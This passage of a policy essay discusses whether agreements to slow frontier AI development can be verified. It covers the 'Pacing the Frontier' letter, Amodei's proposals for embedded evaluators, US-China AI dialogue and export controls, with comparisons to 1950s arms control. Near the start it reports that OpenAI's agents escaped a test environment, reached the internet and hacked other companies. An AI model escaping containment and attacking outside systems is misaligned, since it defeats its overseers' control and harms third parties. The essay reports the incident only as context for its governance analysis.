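The argument is sound for a permanent ban on every model above some fixed ability, if training methods keep improving. It is much weaker for a limit on the very largest training runs over the next few years, which governments can check using satellites and chip records. Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments could probably verify many kinds of agreement even if they needed one very soon, provided they had the political will and some cooperation from the inspected states, because wider physical access can often replace missing technology. They also say that most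 of the methods they describe need years of development. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much access governments would grant and how long a treaty would have to last. A five-year agreement that gave safety researchers more time could be worth having even if nobody could enforce it afterward.

The Perkins panel judged the cut-off in much the same way in 1961, without insisting that inspectors catch everything.

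### The letter and the essays

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which runs a site where developers share models. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, then said in an interview, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development," according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

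On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Nolan (2026) wrote in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories wanted the means to slow down if that ever became necessary.

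The letter treats poor verification as a problem to solve before anyone decides whether to slow down. The 1955 equivalent would have been a request for a research programme on finding hidden plutonium, with no commitment to disarm.

Amodei went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's.
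2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "while taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance".

He compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to admitting them whether or not others did. He also called this the key to verifying any promise to slow down. Altman agreed with him about pacing and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the proposal, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

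Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that competition makes AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. A slowdown could preserve the leader's advantage, as Stassen's freeze would have done for the United States in 1955. That gives Anthropic a commercial reason to support one, but it doesn't show that Amodei's worry is insincere, and Karpf did not claim that it was.

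In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reported in November that Anthropic had begun working with the evaluators. He also proposed principles for a law, including speed limits to keep AI systems from fully taking over the work of improving themselves. But he still thought stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". In December the blogger thezvi replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's idea of good practice remained "woefully inadequate".

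### Washington and Beijing

The governments have been more cautious about limits than the companies. Alberto reports that President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

The United States and China did agree to talk. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described candid and constructive exchanges during trade consultations on about 20 September. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, from the think tank Center for American Progress, had urged both sides to use the September talks to discuss a slowdown. The leaders met a few days later, and the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China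 agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. According to InfoCom's Greek report, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the announcement left open which incidents would count, what each side would tell the other and when the channel would start.

VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, who says that each government would first have to make its own companies report incidents, and that the two would then need to agree on a threshold. Neither could check that the other had reported everything. This matters less for a warning channel than for a limit on training, since a government that hides an accident gains little military advantage and may lose help in containing it. Chris McGuire, a former US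 official, thought that the September results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. He said the United States was ahead, but China was close enough to believe it could catch up.

On 11 November, the Russian state agency Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said the US and Chinese governments expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and keeping people in control of them. This falls far short of inspection, but it could help with the least developed part of verification, because inspectors cannot know what to look for until the two governments agree on what makes a model dangerous.

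### Which refusals rest on verification

The table gives the main reasons that people have stated in public, and whether a hypothetical machine that revealed every undeclared chip, every secret training run and every copy of a model would answer them. The last column is inference.

| Position | Stated reason | Would the machine answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, on coordinating with China | Compliance is hard to verify; China must not overtake | The first, yes; the second, if the agreement preserved the American lead |
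| Amodei, against a pause | Authoritarian states must not build AI first; AI has great benefits; companies can build it safely | Only the first |
| Trump, against a slowdown | The winner in AI wins overall | Unclear |
| Global Times, against Amodei's plan | It would hold China back | No |
| Karpf, against industry control | Companies should not police themselves | No |

Amodei's second reason for caution about China is that it could overtake during a slowdown, which has little to do with verification. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants to prevent this by keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. Anthropic had already argued in May, in a paper about AI leadership in 2028, that democracies must stay ahead and that their advantage in computing makes this possible. An agreement on those terms would leave China behind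 for good, and in 1955 the Joint Chiefs doubted that the Soviet Union would accept permanent inferiority.

Export controls both help and hinder verification. They concentrate chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments need to admit inspectors, as Scher and Thiergart note. But they also give Chinese buyers a reason to obtain chips through untraceable channels, which increases the number of chips unaccounted for. Baker and colleagues suggest that if inspectors could check how buyers used exported chips, the United States might not need to ban the sales, and American companies would earn more.

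Trump's remark doesn't show whether he would prefer a race to a slowdown that bound China equally. That preference distinguishes Deadlock from the Prisoner's Dilemma. In both, each side would most like to race while the other stops, so anyone in either situation could say that winning is what counts. Vice President J. D. Vance came closer to addressing that preference in May 2025, when he told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he did not know whether the government could pause AI, because China might not pause as well. Better verification would help with that worry, although it would not make China sign an agreement.

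Some people are undecided about slowing AI down for reasons that inspection could not change. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are not certain that the benefits of slowing down would outweigh the drawbacks, partly because governments might regulate badly. They still want the United States to pay for verification technology now. In the full report for the Institute for Progress, they recommend using the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. They would also like a longer American lead over China, which they think would give more time to manage the risks and more leverage in negotiations.

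### The six signs applied

Amodei is the best case for the six signs, because he wants some agreement and names verification as an obstacle to a wider one.

He doesn't quantify the doubt in his summary of the three steps. It would be useful to know how large a secret Chinese training run would have to be to threaten the American lead, because engineers would then know what their instruments had to detect. He raised the doubt before China had conceded anything, so he was not looking for a way out of an offer, but this also means the sign has not really been tested.

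The doubt applies to coordination with China but not to the slowdown among American companies. He does not raise it there because he offers embedded evaluators to solve that problem.

He has said what would satisfy him for companies, and the standard is quite demanding. For China, he names the difficulty in his summary but no level of access that would be enough. A natural question is whether he would accept the same evaluators in Chinese laboratories, and whether he would let evaluators whom Beijing trusted into Anthropic. Dulles put much the same question to the NATO allies in July 1955.

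He supported the work on verification by signing the July letter and opening his own company to evaluators. This is more than most Western governments did in 1955, although checking a willing company is far easier than checking a rival state. Detection has barely improved since he demanded inspection, so there has been no chance to see whether he would demand less as it improves. With two of the signs untested, the evidence slightly favours a sincere doubt. It does little to show whether that doubt decides his position, because he also wants to keep the American lead.

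Most of the signs can't be applied to the US government, since Trump did not give verification as his reason. Research is the exception, because the government could pay for verification technology without promising to slow down, as the July letter and the IFP report both recommend. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, in the newsletter amodo, says that such work has begun and cites as a model Project Vela, the American program that developed ways to detect nuclear tests. Vela started in 1959, while officials were still arguing about how many inspections a test ban needed, and its instruments helped to reduce the number the United States asked for. If Washington later refuses a limit on AI on the grounds that nobody can check it, outsiders will want to know how much it spent on looking for a way to check. Low spending would not prove that the refusal was a pretext, because the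 government might not have wanted a treaty and had no doubts it needed to resolve.

The Chinese government's view of inspection is harder to determine. The Global Times objected to American motives and to limits that would hold China back, but neither complaint concerns verification. Inspectors who counted chips in China would also learn how many had arrived despite American export controls, and how far behind or ahead the country was. Khrushchev had a similar reason to keep foreigners away from his airfields in 1955, yet he offered control posts at some of them. Outsiders cannot tell whether the Chinese leadership would make a comparable offer, because no one has published internal records like those that showed what Khrushchev told his colleagues about disarmament.
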